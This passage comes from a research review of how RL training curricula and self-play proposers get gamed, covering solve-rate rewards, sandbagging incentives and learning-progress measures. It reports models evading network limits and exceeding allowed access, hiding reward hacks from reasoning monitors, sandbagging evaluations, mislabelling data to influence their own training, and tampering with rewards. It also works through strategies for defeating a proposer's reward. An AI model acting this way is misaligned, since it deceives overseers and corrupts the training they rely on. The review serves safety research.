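Researchers planted the loopholes in these experiments or left them open on purpose, and the models that Deng and colleagues trained were small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives figures from the training of a much more capable model. Anthropic used an automated tool to review several hundred thousand training transcripts. The model tried to get around network restrictions and download data from the internet that would let it skip part of the task in about 0.05% of training episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2% of episodes, it gained more access than the task allowed, for instance by recovering information that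 had been deliberately hidden from it.

Such rates would have no visible effect on whether a model passes a success threshold if the exploits were spread evenly over training. But a gate usually measures one environment at a time, and the rate there can be much higher than the average. If a single environment had supplied one in every thousand episodes, and all the successful downloads had occurred in it, the exploit would have accounted for 10% of the attempts there.

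Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more serious episode from the same model's training. In February 2026, the company noticed signs of reward hacking and discarded three days of reinforcement learning by returning to an earlier checkpoint. The model had been writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traced the habit to other environments whose prompts did mention one. The model had also been adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company changed the environments before it resumed training.

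By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and hacks and faulty set-ups were appearing faster than staff could fix them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments. That figure includes broken tasks, configuration errors and hackable environments, so it doesn't measure how many verifiers could be exploited. Some flawed environments still got through checks before training, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

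To see what happens without such protections, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its real environments that were known to be hackable. In later simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In an automated curriculum, a policy that learns to exploit one verifier might also attack the code that decides on promotion. However, Anthropic tested simulated reward tampering, not a curriculum gate.

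Monitoring a policy's written reasoning can reveal exploits that the verifier misses, but training can make this less effective. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with the signs, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

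In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. But silent hacking may have other causes too. In experiments with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that a penalty for drifting from the original model led a policy to hack while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Anthropic also found a few training episodes of Mythos Preview in which the model's internal activity, but not its written reasoning, showed it considering how a grader would score its work.

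Silent hacks inflate the measured solve rate at any gate that relies on written reasoning to filter out exploits. The earlier policy has a true solve rate of 40%, and its exploit lifts the measured rate to 90%, so 50 of every 100 attempts are exploits. Suppose the gate counts as a failure every attempt whose reasoning mentions the exploit. If 11.2% of the exploits are silent, about six pass and the measured rate is 46%, close to the true rate. If 36.4% are silent, about 18 pass and the measured rate is 58%, although the policy's skill is the same.

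## Would a model hold back to stay on easier tasks?

An exploit raises a policy's measured success rate above its true one. A policy could also lower its measured rate by deliberately failing tasks it can solve, which would keep it on an easier level. Researchers call this sandbagging. Since promotion makes the next tasks harder, a policy that optimized for reward on future tasks might have an incentive to sandbag.

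### What holding back would be worth

Suppose a policy solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and each success earns a reward of 1. After every 100 easy tasks, the gate counts the successes and permanently moves the policy to hard tasks if there were 80 or more. The run has 1,000 tasks left.

If the policy does its best, it will almost certainly pass the first test. It earns about 90 on the first hundred tasks and 30 on each hundred after that, or 360 in total. If it instead deliberately lowers its success rate on easy tasks to 70%, each test has a 1.6% chance of promoting it, and its expected total is about 670.

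The learner doesn't need to look far ahead for this to pay. Holding back costs 20 successes in the current hundred tasks and gains 40 in every later hundred. Let γ be the value the learner now places on a success one hundred tasks later, with a success today worth 1. If the run continues indefinitely and lucky promotions are ignored, holding back is better when

70 / (1 − γ) > 90 + 30γ / (1 − γ)

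which simplifies to γ > 1/3. A learner with γ = 0 counts only its current reward and always does its best.

The incentive to hold back is weaker if the policy learns quickly after promotion. If its success rate on hard tasks rose steadily from 30% to 90% over the remaining 900 tasks, it would earn a total reward of about 630 by doing its best, nearly as much as by holding back.

A model also gains from holding back only if the next level is much harder. In TRON's environments, where each level is only slightly harder than the last, a policy that solves 82% of problems at one level might solve 78.5% at the next. To avoid promotion reliably, it would have to score well below TRON's 80% threshold, which would lower its score more than the harder problems would. A walking robot that moves straight from flat ground to stairs faces a much bigger drop in performance. But if the difficulty rises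 after a fixed time whatever the score, as in Wu's traffic-light controller, failing can only delay the change.

### Why the usual update doesn't reward it

GRPO is a policy-gradient method. In simplified form, this means that rollout i changes the weights in proportion to

A_i × ∇ log π(rollout i | task)

Here A_i is the rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus its group's average reward. The other factor is the direction to move the weights to make that rollout more likely. The formula has no term for later tasks.

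If a policy deliberately fails two of its eight rollouts on an easy task and solves the other six, the average reward is 0.75, so each deliberate failure has an advantage of −0.75 and each success +0.25. The update makes holding back less likely, even if those two failures kept the policy below the advancement threshold. Each easy task that follows has its own group of rollouts and its own average, so none of its reward is credited to the earlier failures that made it possible.

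The baseline also removes the penalty for being promoted. When the policy moves from easy tasks to hard ones, its average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.3, but the update subtracts that average from each reward. A success on a hard task then has an advantage of +0.7, compared with +0.1 on an easy one.

Ordinary training of this kind therefore works against holding back. That conclusion comes from the form of the update. Measuring the effect in a real run would be a stronger test. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) might help with this, since it offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

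The argument fails if a model's behavior on one task can be credited with reward from later tasks. Engineers could cause this directly by treating a series of tasks as one long episode and rewarding the total, which makes γ greater than zero. A second process that selects among learners by their long-run reward can have the same effect without anyone intending it. A model might also work out how its results will affect its training.

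### What an outer loop can bring out

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the effect of adding such a selection process in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. A curriculum that responds to the solver's results causes this shift, because the results determine which tasks come next. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it weren't there, and asked which training methods lead the learner to act on it.

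In one of their tests, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating resembles holding back at a gate, since the learner gives up reward now for better conditions later. The researchers set γ to 0, so a learner that behaved as intended would defect.

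With a simple policy-gradient method and no outer loop, the learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often cooperated more than they defected, even though each learner's update was still based only on the current reward. Larger populations and shorter intervals between selections made this more common.

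A longer time horizon doesn't fully explain the effect, which appeared even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago and so has a higher current reward. They tested this with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings. Even with no outer loop and γ again set to 0, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

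That result is a reason not to assume that every short-sighted learner is safe. A similar error could arise in a curriculum if a method compared the average reward of careless work, done mostly on easy tasks, with that of thorough work, done mostly on hard ones. GRPO avoids this particular error by comparing rollouts on the same task.

An outer loop could bring the error back. Imagine 20 solvers, each with its own copy of the two-level curriculum. One holds back and scores 70% on easy tasks, while the other 19 have moved up and score 30% on hard ones. Suppose the outer loop ranks them by average reward, and each of the top four replaces one of the bottom four. Selection alone would then fill the population with copies of the solver that holds back after six rounds. Between rounds, each solver's own update would push it towards doing its best, so the outcome depends on which process is faster.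 This may be one reason frequent selection had a stronger effect in the experiments.

Engineers who compare training runs by average reward and keep the best one are also running an outer loop. They would favour a run whose curriculum stalled because of a bug as much as one whose policy held back. The simplest protection is to compare all runs on the same tasks at the same difficulty.

Krueger and colleagues also tested context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except that learners in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. A curriculum could similarly rotate solvers between copies, so that a solver that failed on purpose would leave the easy tasks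 to another.

However, context swapping did not work well in a more complex simulation of a news recommender whose choices changed what readers liked and which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner but also caused larger changes in readers' interests. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so a weak learner may show no sign of an incentive that a stronger one would act on.

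### Models that reason about their own training

A model that understands the rule could hold back without an outer loop. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, worked out what an ideal planner would do in a related situation, a safety evaluation. Their simulated agent earns reward from dangerous actions, and evaluators shut it down if its total score over 50 tests reaches a limit. If it stays below the limit, it can go on earning reward after the evaluation. The value of its best plan is therefore

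reward during the evaluation + (chance of passing) × (reward afterwards)

The most rewarding action earns 78.4 points on average, so an agent that always chose it would reach a limit of 1,000 points after about 13 tests. The optimal agent chooses it for the first five to ten tests and then mixes in lower-scoring actions. With a limit of 200, it switches much sooner, mostly to an action that averages 2.4 points. A larger reward after the evaluation also makes the agent more willing to hold back. These results describe a planner that knows the rule and cares about what happens after the evaluation, and a language model in training may do neither.

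Language models have sometimes underperformed to avoid the consequences of a high score. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged during evaluations to avoid losing capabilities it could use to pursue a long-term goal. This shows that a model can connect its score with a later consequence. But the goals in GPT-5's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was, so the result doesn't show that a model would prefer easy training tasks if nobody had given it a goal.

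In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe more recent evidence from transcripts of standard behavioural tests of GLM-5.3, a large language model. The model occasionally reasoned that its outputs might become training data and that its actions could therefore affect how future models behave. In some cases, when deciding what to do, it took into account that a misaligned action might be reinforced and become more likely later. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers hadn't tried to prompt such reasoning.

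Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, the model seemed to protect goals it attributed to its developers, but they warn that the same reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that this reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, from the model's habit of reasoning about how it would be scored.

GLM-5.3 considered which behaviours training would reinforce. To hold back on purpose at a gate, a solver would need to reason in a similar way about which tasks its success would bring, and it would also have to care about its reward on those tasks. A model that wanted only the reward for its current task would try to solve it.

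The model would also have to hold back often enough to affect promotion. A policy that can solve 95% of the problems at its highest level would have to fail on purpose in more than 5% of its attempts to bring its average below RLVE's 90% threshold. It usually can't see the results of its other attempts, so it would have to make this choice separately in each one. Occasional reasoning about training, of the kind seen in GLM-5.3, might not change whether the model is promoted.

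A model can also misunderstand its situation. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises that it is being tested on whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that following them will earn the reward. OpenAI also found that by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities, the reasoning in some scenarios was so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. Such elaborate reasoning would make it harder to establish from what a model writes that it had failed a task on purpose.

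Changing the consequence while keeping the task the same gives clearer evidence. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* describes an Anthropic experiment that did this. Claude had to label another Claude model's refusal to follow an instruction, and learned that the correct label would help train such refusals away. It often gave the wrong label. When the researchers reversed the effect on training, wrong labels became much less common. The account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, Claude gave up correct answers because of their expected effect on later training. That is close to what holding back would require, although Claude was protecting a behaviour rather than trying to get easier tasks.

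Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, have also studied models that researchers trained to resist reinforcement learning.

None of these studies tested whether a solver would fail on purpose to avoid harder tasks. A curriculum that stops advancing is weak evidence of deliberate failure, because a faulty controller or unsolvable problems can also stop it.

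## How does a model that writes its own tasks game a target solve rate?

In an ordinary update, a solver that fails on purpose gets no credit for the easier tasks that follow. But a proposer's reward depends directly on the solver's results, so the update reinforces any task that produces the target mix of successes and failures, whether or not the solver learns from it.

Suppose the target is a solve rate of 50%. A geometry problem meets it if the solver finds the key step in half of its attempts. The question "Did my coin land heads or tails?" also meets it, because the solver can only guess. Practice can raise the solve rate on the geometry problem but not on the coin question, yet a reward based only on the solve rate is the same for both.

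### Three rewards built on a solve rate

*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a single model both to write programming tasks and to solve them, and aims for tasks that "maximize learnability". Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, give the proposer's reward for a valid task as

1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. R-Zero, which works with mathematical questions, uses a reward that peaks in the middle:

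1 − 2|s − 0.5|

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to real software. One model alternates between breaking a codebase and repairing it. To break it, the model explores the code and works out how to run the tests. It then submits a patch that introduces a bug, a patch that weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug, a script that runs the tests, and a program that reads their output. Automatic checks confirm, among other things, that some tests that passed on the original code fail on the broken version. When repairing the code, the model sees the test patch in reverse, which shows what behaviour to restore, and typically makes eight attempts.

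Each repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 if they don't. The reward for the bug is

- −1 if it fails the automatic checks
- −α if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise

with α set to 0.8. For a valid bug, this is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1 + α and then lowered by α, so the two rewards rank valid tasks in the same order.

| Successful attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
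|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.575 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

Absolute Zero treats a low but nonzero solve rate as a sign that the solver can do a task but hasn't mastered it. Wei and colleagues similarly take it as a sign that a bug is near the limit of what the solver can repair. The case for R-Zero's 50% target is that outcomes vary most there, which gives the solver's update the strongest signal.

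All three interpretations assume that successful attempts contain something the failed ones lack. That assumption is false for the coin question, and one can't tell this from the solve rate.

### The target that eight attempts create

In the SWE-RL column, the reward is highest for a bug that the solver repairs in exactly one of eight attempts. But a proposer that targeted this result would often get no repairs at all. It receives only the result of the eight attempts, not the bug's true solve rate p, and when p = 1/8 the solver fails all eight about a third of the time.

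The expected reward takes this risk into account. If the formula 1 − (1 + α)s applied to every result, the average would be 1 − (1 + α)p. It does give the right value when all eight attempts succeed. When none do, it gives 1 instead of −α, which is too high by 1 + α, and this happens with probability (1 − p)⁸. Subtracting the excess gives

expected reward = 1 − (1 + α)p − (1 + α)(1 − p)⁸

The maximum is where the slope is zero, which means 8(1 − p)⁷ = 1, or

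p = 1 − (1/8)^(1/7) ≈ 0.26

The value of α drops out, so changing it doesn't move the target. At α = 0.8, the maximum expected reward is about 0.37. Wei and colleagues put the best solve rate at "around 0.2" from a plot of the same curve. That is slightly low, but it makes little difference because the curve is flat near its top. The expected reward is 0.34 at a solve rate of 20% and stays within 0.04 of the maximum up to 33%.

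α changes the penalty for a valid bug at the wrong difficulty relative to the penalty for an invalid one. When α is 0.8, a bug that the solver always repairs scores only slightly better than one that fails the checks.

The target solve rate depends heavily on the number of attempts the solver makes at each task. With G attempts, the solve rate that maximizes the proposer's reward is 1 − G^(−1/(G − 1)), which is 37% for four attempts, 17% for sixteen and 6% for sixty-four. Halving the number of attempts to save computing time would therefore also push the proposer toward easier tasks. The same holds for Absolute Zero's reward, but R-Zero's is symmetrical, so its target stays at 50% however many attempts the solver makes.

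### Two strategies that would defeat the reward

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues ask what a sufficiently intelligent proposer would do with such a reward. Self-play made programs superhuman at chess and Go, where each side can win only by playing better. With this reward, however, the proposer has strategies that maximize its reward while the solver learns nothing useful. The analysis is theoretical, and Wei and colleagues did not observe a proposer using these strategies.

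If their "dominant challenger" can write the tests, it writes one that passes at random with the ideal probability, whatever the solver does. About two of eight repairs then pass, and the proposer gets its best possible expected reward. The solver's update reinforces those two, although they passed only by chance. Over many such tasks, the updates have no consistent direction.

The obvious countermeasures don't fully work. If the system requires tests to give the same result every time, the proposer can write a test that passes or fails code based on a pseudo-random number calculated from its text. The same repair then always gets the same result, but eight different repairs still get unrelated results. If the system requires the original code to pass, the proposer can write the test to check for that exact code and pass it.

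Self-play SWE-RL restores the original test files before grading, so a model cannot change its grade by editing them. But the proposer still supplies the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results, and it might be able to hide a random failure in either. Wei and colleagues point out that even if the tests were completely fixed, the proposer could put the random failure in the codebase and scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver cannot find it. The solver would then do best by leaving the code unchanged.

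To use this strategy, a proposer must understand the reward well enough to design tasks around it. Wei and colleagues add that even a superintelligent proposer might never find the strategy if it were unaware of its own setting.

The "tunnel-vision challenger" is much less demanding. It finds one feature that controls difficulty and keeps adjusting it. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where the proposer only has to add digits as the solver improves. A proposer can also chain several moderately difficult tasks together and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver gets each task right 80% of the time, a chain of six has a solve rate of 0.8⁶, or 26%. When the solver reaches 90% per task, a chain of thirteen brings the rate back to 25%.

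In tunnel vision, the tasks are valid and the solver learns from them at first. But the proposer writes tasks for only one narrow skill, so the solver becomes more reliable at that skill alone and eventually stops improving even there. This requires no planning, because the training update reinforces each small adjustment that brings the solve rate closer to the target. Tunnel vision is therefore the more likely of the two cases in present systems.

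Wei and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-play should stop before both sides have fully explored the game. They recommend grounding the proposer in large and varied real data, such as code repositories, and keeping the proposer close to the strategy in its original instructions. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the model keeps training on human text, because two copies of a model could drift into a private language that suits the game better.

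Their own training followed this advice. After 150 steps of self-play, a 32-billion-parameter coding model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues checked by people, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The standard error on the first benchmark is about 2 points. The model also stayed ahead of one trained on the same codebases with human-written issues and tests. The gains are hard to explain as practice on the test format, because the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and self-play never did. They show that a gameable reward can still support useful training for 150 steps, but the theory concerns what happens when optimisation goes much further.

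### A proposer that collapsed under a sound verifier

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier work and tracked what the proposer wrote. They used Lean, a language for mathematical proofs whose compiler checks every step. A solver has little chance of getting a false proof accepted, so the experiment largely separates gaming by the proposer from gaming of the verifier.

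The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems. Three copies of a 7-billion-parameter prover took different roles. For each theorem not yet proved, the Conjecturer wrote a simpler related statement meant to serve as a stepping stone. The Solver made eight attempts at both the original and the new statement. The Guide, which stayed frozen after a short preparation, scored each new statement for quality. The Conjecturer's reward was the product of two parts:

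reward = (solve-rate reward) × (Guide score)

The solve-rate reward is 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero, but falls to zero if no attempt succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide score adds up points for relevance to the target theorem, a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions, but is zero if the conclusion is very complex.

Without the Guide, the Conjecturer drifted towards conclusions of the form "A or B or C". The share of conclusions with this form rose from under 10% in the original theorems to over 80% in the Conjecturer's statements, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the original theorems.

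Bailey and colleagues don't explain why this form worked. A likely reason is that it makes difficulty easy to control. "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so adding parts makes the statement less likely to be impossible to prove, while the clutter keeps the proof from being easy to find. If so, the Conjecturer had learned something close to the single difficulty control of the tunnel-vision strategy.

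The collapse looked like success by the usual measure, the number of suitable training tasks. At about 4 million generated proofs, the Conjecturer without the Guide began to produce far more statements that the Solver could learn from. But at every point in the run, the Solver proved fewer of the original theorems without the Guide than with it.

The damage was modest, however. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and estimated that it would level off at 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The estimate for the main run varies by about 1.1 points when they refit the curve to random halves of its data, so the 1.6-point gap is weak evidence on its own that the Guide helps, and the lead that the run with the Guide held throughout is better evidence. Even without the Guide, the system did substantially better than reinforcement learning on the original theorems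 alone.

A more damaging failure occurred when the researchers also stopped showing the Conjecturer the unproved theorems and just asked it for interesting statements. It still produced many that were hard but not impossible for the Solver. These statements didn't help the Solver prove the original theorems, and the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a proposer meeting its solve-rate target with tasks that don't help. It also suggests that tying each task to an unproved theorem protected the system more than the Guide did.

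The Guide's instructions explicitly penalise "or" conclusions, so the low share of them under the Guide is not independent evidence of quality. Bailey and colleagues wrote those instructions after reading the statements generated in a long test run and identifying their flaws. The Guide therefore blocks exploits that people had already noticed. The researchers expect that a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, where the useful stepping stones change as the Solver improves.

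The full system had sustained success on its fixed set of theorems. After about 200 rounds, it had proved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family proves with four attempts at each. That comparison favors the small model, which had made some 1,600 attempts at each theorem it had not yet proved and had trained on the results. A better sign of progress is that the full system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved in 4 million generations, although the full system had twice as many generations.

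The same study shows that a solve rate depends on how varied the solver's attempts are as well as how hard the task is, so a proposer can miss its target even with suitable tasks if the solver becomes too predictable. When Bailey and colleagues trained the Solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, its attempts at a given problem soon became nearly identical. Because the attempts then tended to succeed or fail together, solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the Conjecturer had almost no reward to learn from. The system levelled off at essentially the same point as CISPO with no Conjecturer.

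### Generic tasks, trivial bugs and unstable questions

The proposer has more ways to game the target when questions have no single right answer. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) train a proposer to write open-ended tasks, such as summaries and plans, from Wikipedia articles. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information. A frozen copy of the original model reads the article, writes a list of criteria and marks the answers. The proposer's reward for difficulty uses R-Zero's formula with the average mark in place of the solve rate, so it peaks when answers meet half the criteria on average.

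In the full system, a task earns this reward only if it names things the solver can identify and is relevant to the article. When Kwan and colleagues removed these checks, the proposer increasingly wrote generic tasks that ignored the article but still produced middling marks. After three rounds of self-play without the checks, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 37.7 to 37.4, compared with a final score of 43.1 for the full system.

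An average mark is easier to exploit than a solve rate. If attempts can only pass or fail, an average of 50% means that half passed and half failed. With partial credit, every answer to a vague task could meet the same half of the criteria. The average would be on target, but the solver would learn nothing from comparing answers that all had the same mark. Kwan and colleagues chose the 50% target because the variance of the marks can be greatest there, but in a case like this it would be zero. They don't report how much the marks varied on the generic tasks, so it's unclear whether this contributed to the failure.

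In a separate experiment that removed a penalty on long answers, it was the solver that gamed the system. It wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to mark them higher, and the final average fell to 32.8. Both failures were barely visible in the first two rounds and became clear only in the third. The proposer in Bailey's experiment also collapsed late. A short trial of a self-generated curriculum can therefore miss the problem.

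A model can also write bad tasks without gaming the reward. When Wei and colleagues gave their model only a simple instruction to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. These taught the solver little, and this version performed worst of the three they compared. The reward doesn't favour trivial bugs, since a bug that the solver always repairs earns −0.8, close to the penalty for an invalid one. The one-line changes were probably the model's default response to a vague instruction, which the reward was too weak to correct. The model did best with instructions that had it remove large pieces of code for some tasks and undo past changes from the project's history for others.

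In *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), one model writes questions about long documents as the proposer, answers them as the solver, and judges the answers. To keep the proposer from repeating itself, a memory shows it the last three questions that the solver could answer, with instructions to write something harder. Without this memory, question difficulty became erratic and the final score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell by 2.9 points. Another safeguard discards questions that the model can answer without the documents, and removing it lowered the score by 1.0 point. Both safeguards help, but a lower score without them doesn't establish that the proposer had been gaming its reward.

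### Does the choice of target matter?

Evidence so far suggests that the shape of the reward usually has only a small effect on training, which suggests that proposers are not optimising hard against the solve rate.

Wei and colleagues replaced their reward with a simpler one that ignores the solver's results and gives +1 to a bug that passes the automatic checks and −1 to one that fails. The final model was almost as good. They suggest that a single noisy number gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug hard. The amount of noise in the original reward supports this explanation. For a bug with a true solve rate of 26%, the reward from eight attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.44, but on average it is only 0.28 higher than the reward for a bug the solver repairs half the time. The proposer would need many comparable bugs to tell the two apart.

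Self-play SWE-RL may have avoided the coin-toss and tunnel-vision strategies partly because its proposer hardly responded to the solve rate, so its benchmark gains may be a weak test of the theory. A system with a stronger signal, from more attempts or longer training, would be a better test.

Chae and colleagues changed the target solve rate by training Absolute Zero's model with R-Zero's reward, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's gains probably come from other parts of its design. They tested one framework, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

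Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the shape of the reward did matter in SPELL. Their reward is a bell curve centred on a 50% solve rate, and it gave a higher final pass rate than Absolute Zero's or R-Zero's reward. They attribute this to questions for which the proposer supplied a wrong answer. A solver that reasons correctly will fail such a question nearly every time but may match the wrong answer once by accident. For one match in eight, the reward is 0.875 under Absolute Zero's formula, 0.25 under R-Zero's and only 0.08 on the bell curve. Absolute Zero has less of this problem because it runs its programs to get the right answers, which may be why moving its target to 50% brought no benefit. A wider bell curve, which gives very hard and very easy questions a higher reward, lowered SPELL's score by 1.5 points.

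Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Skill Self-Play* that a proposer can reach a 50% target with badly posed or unsolvable tasks, and they reward it only for tasks that pass a validity check. They don't measure how often this happens. In their ordinary self-play baseline, the tasks that survived filtering had an average solve rate of about 70%, well above the target. That may be another sign of a weak signal, but part of the gap probably comes from the filter. In their full system, at least, the filter keeps a task only if the solver's most common answer matches the proposer's, which removes many tasks that the solver usually fails.

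There is also evidence that proposers learn to write harder questions, as intended. Chae and colleagues collected 800 questions from different points in an Absolute Zero run and gave them to two fixed models. Later questions were harder for both, so the difficulty was not specific to the solver the proposer trained with. Yang and colleagues saw a similar rise in difficulty when an outside model answered SPELL's questions. However, harder questions don't guarantee new abilities. On the benchmarks that Chae and colleagues used, the model trained by self-play did better than the original when each had a few attempts per problem, but not when each had many. Self-play seems to have made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

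Freezing the proposer would remove its incentive to game anything, since it would no longer learn from its reward. Three of these studies froze the proposer and reported scores, each with one model and its own benchmarks.

| System | Before self-play | Frozen proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 38.2 | 42.6 | 47.2 |
| SCOPE | 37.7 | 40.5 | 43.1 |
| Skill Self-Play | 60.2 | 64.6 | 66.7 |

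A frozen proposer kept between half and two-thirds of the gain. The rest was lost because its tasks became too easy for the solver, as SCOPE shows most clearly. In SCOPE, the researchers froze the proposer after one round of training, and the solver's average score on its tasks rose to 0.71 by the third round. A proposer that kept training held that average near 0.5.

Bailey and colleagues saw the same thing with theorems. As the Solver learned to prove statements from a frozen Conjecturer, fewer of them remained useful, until the system was doing little more than ordinary reinforcement learning. The frozen version ended with worse performance than the version without a Guide, so a Conjecturer that kept changing improved the Solver more than a frozen one, even though it filled its statements with needless alternatives.

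## Do learning progress, regret or gradient alignment resist gaming better?

A useful geometry problem and a guess about a coin toss can have the same solve rate, so researchers have tried to score tasks by measures closer to their training value. These include the policy's recent improvement on a task, the gap between its result and the best possible one, its gain on other problems after practicing the task, and the direction in which the task would push its weights. The coin toss is a useful test because a good measure should give it no credit.

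### Learning progress

Learning progress is the change in a policy's performance over a window of training. A simple measure for one kind of task is

progress = (solve rate over the latest n attempts) − (solve rate over the n attempts before them)

Accuracy at guessing new coin tosses stays at 50%, so true progress on the coin question is zero, but measured progress usually isn't. With eight attempts in each window, the difference between windows has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Among 100 kinds of coin question, about four would seem to improve by 50 points or more, far ahead of a geometry skill that had really improved by 10. Each window needs about 200 attempts for a real gain of 10 points to be twice the standard deviation, and by then the policy may have mastered the task.

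Relearning a forgotten skill can also count as progress. Suppose a policy's solve rate on geometry rises from 40% to 80%, then falls back to 40% while the policy trains on algebra. When geometry returns, the policy relearns it and is credited with another 40 points of progress. Ten such rounds would add up to 400 points, even though the solve rate never exceeds 80%.

Counting losses as well as gains removes the incentive to forget and relearn, because the changes then add up to the last score minus the first, which is zero over a full cycle. But to detect losses in geometry, the system must keep testing it while training on algebra. Rewarding only gains above the previous best score also works, except that one lucky test can set that best too high and leave later progress unrewarded. Keeping older tasks in the mix, as RLVE does, makes forgetting less likely. These calculations don't establish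 that language-model curricula fall into such cycles.

A recent method for language models estimates progress over a single update. Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, train a neural network, the curator, to choose problems from an existing bank. After each update, the system scores every problem the policy has just practised by averaging, over its rollouts,

(new probability of the rollout / old probability) × advantage

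The score is high if the update made good rollouts more likely and bad ones less likely. Computing it takes only one pass of the updated model over the old rollouts. Gu and colleagues report relative gains of 28.6% over the strongest alternative on a mathematics competition and 30.5% on a set of abstract puzzles.

However, the score is biased upwards because the same rollouts have just trained the policy. Suppose four of eight rollouts pass a test that gives random verdicts, and the update makes those four 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. With advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, the score is +0.05, although the policy's chance of passing on the next attempt is still 50%. Fresh rollouts would remove this bias but take more computing time. The curator can only favour faulty problems already in the bank, but a proposer with the same reward could write new ones.

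### Regret and its estimates

Regret is the best achievable return on a task minus the policy's return. It is zero for a task that the policy has mastered and for one that nobody can solve. But if the task is to predict a particular coin toss, regret stays at 0.5 however long the policy practises, because the best possible answer is always right and a guess is right half the time.

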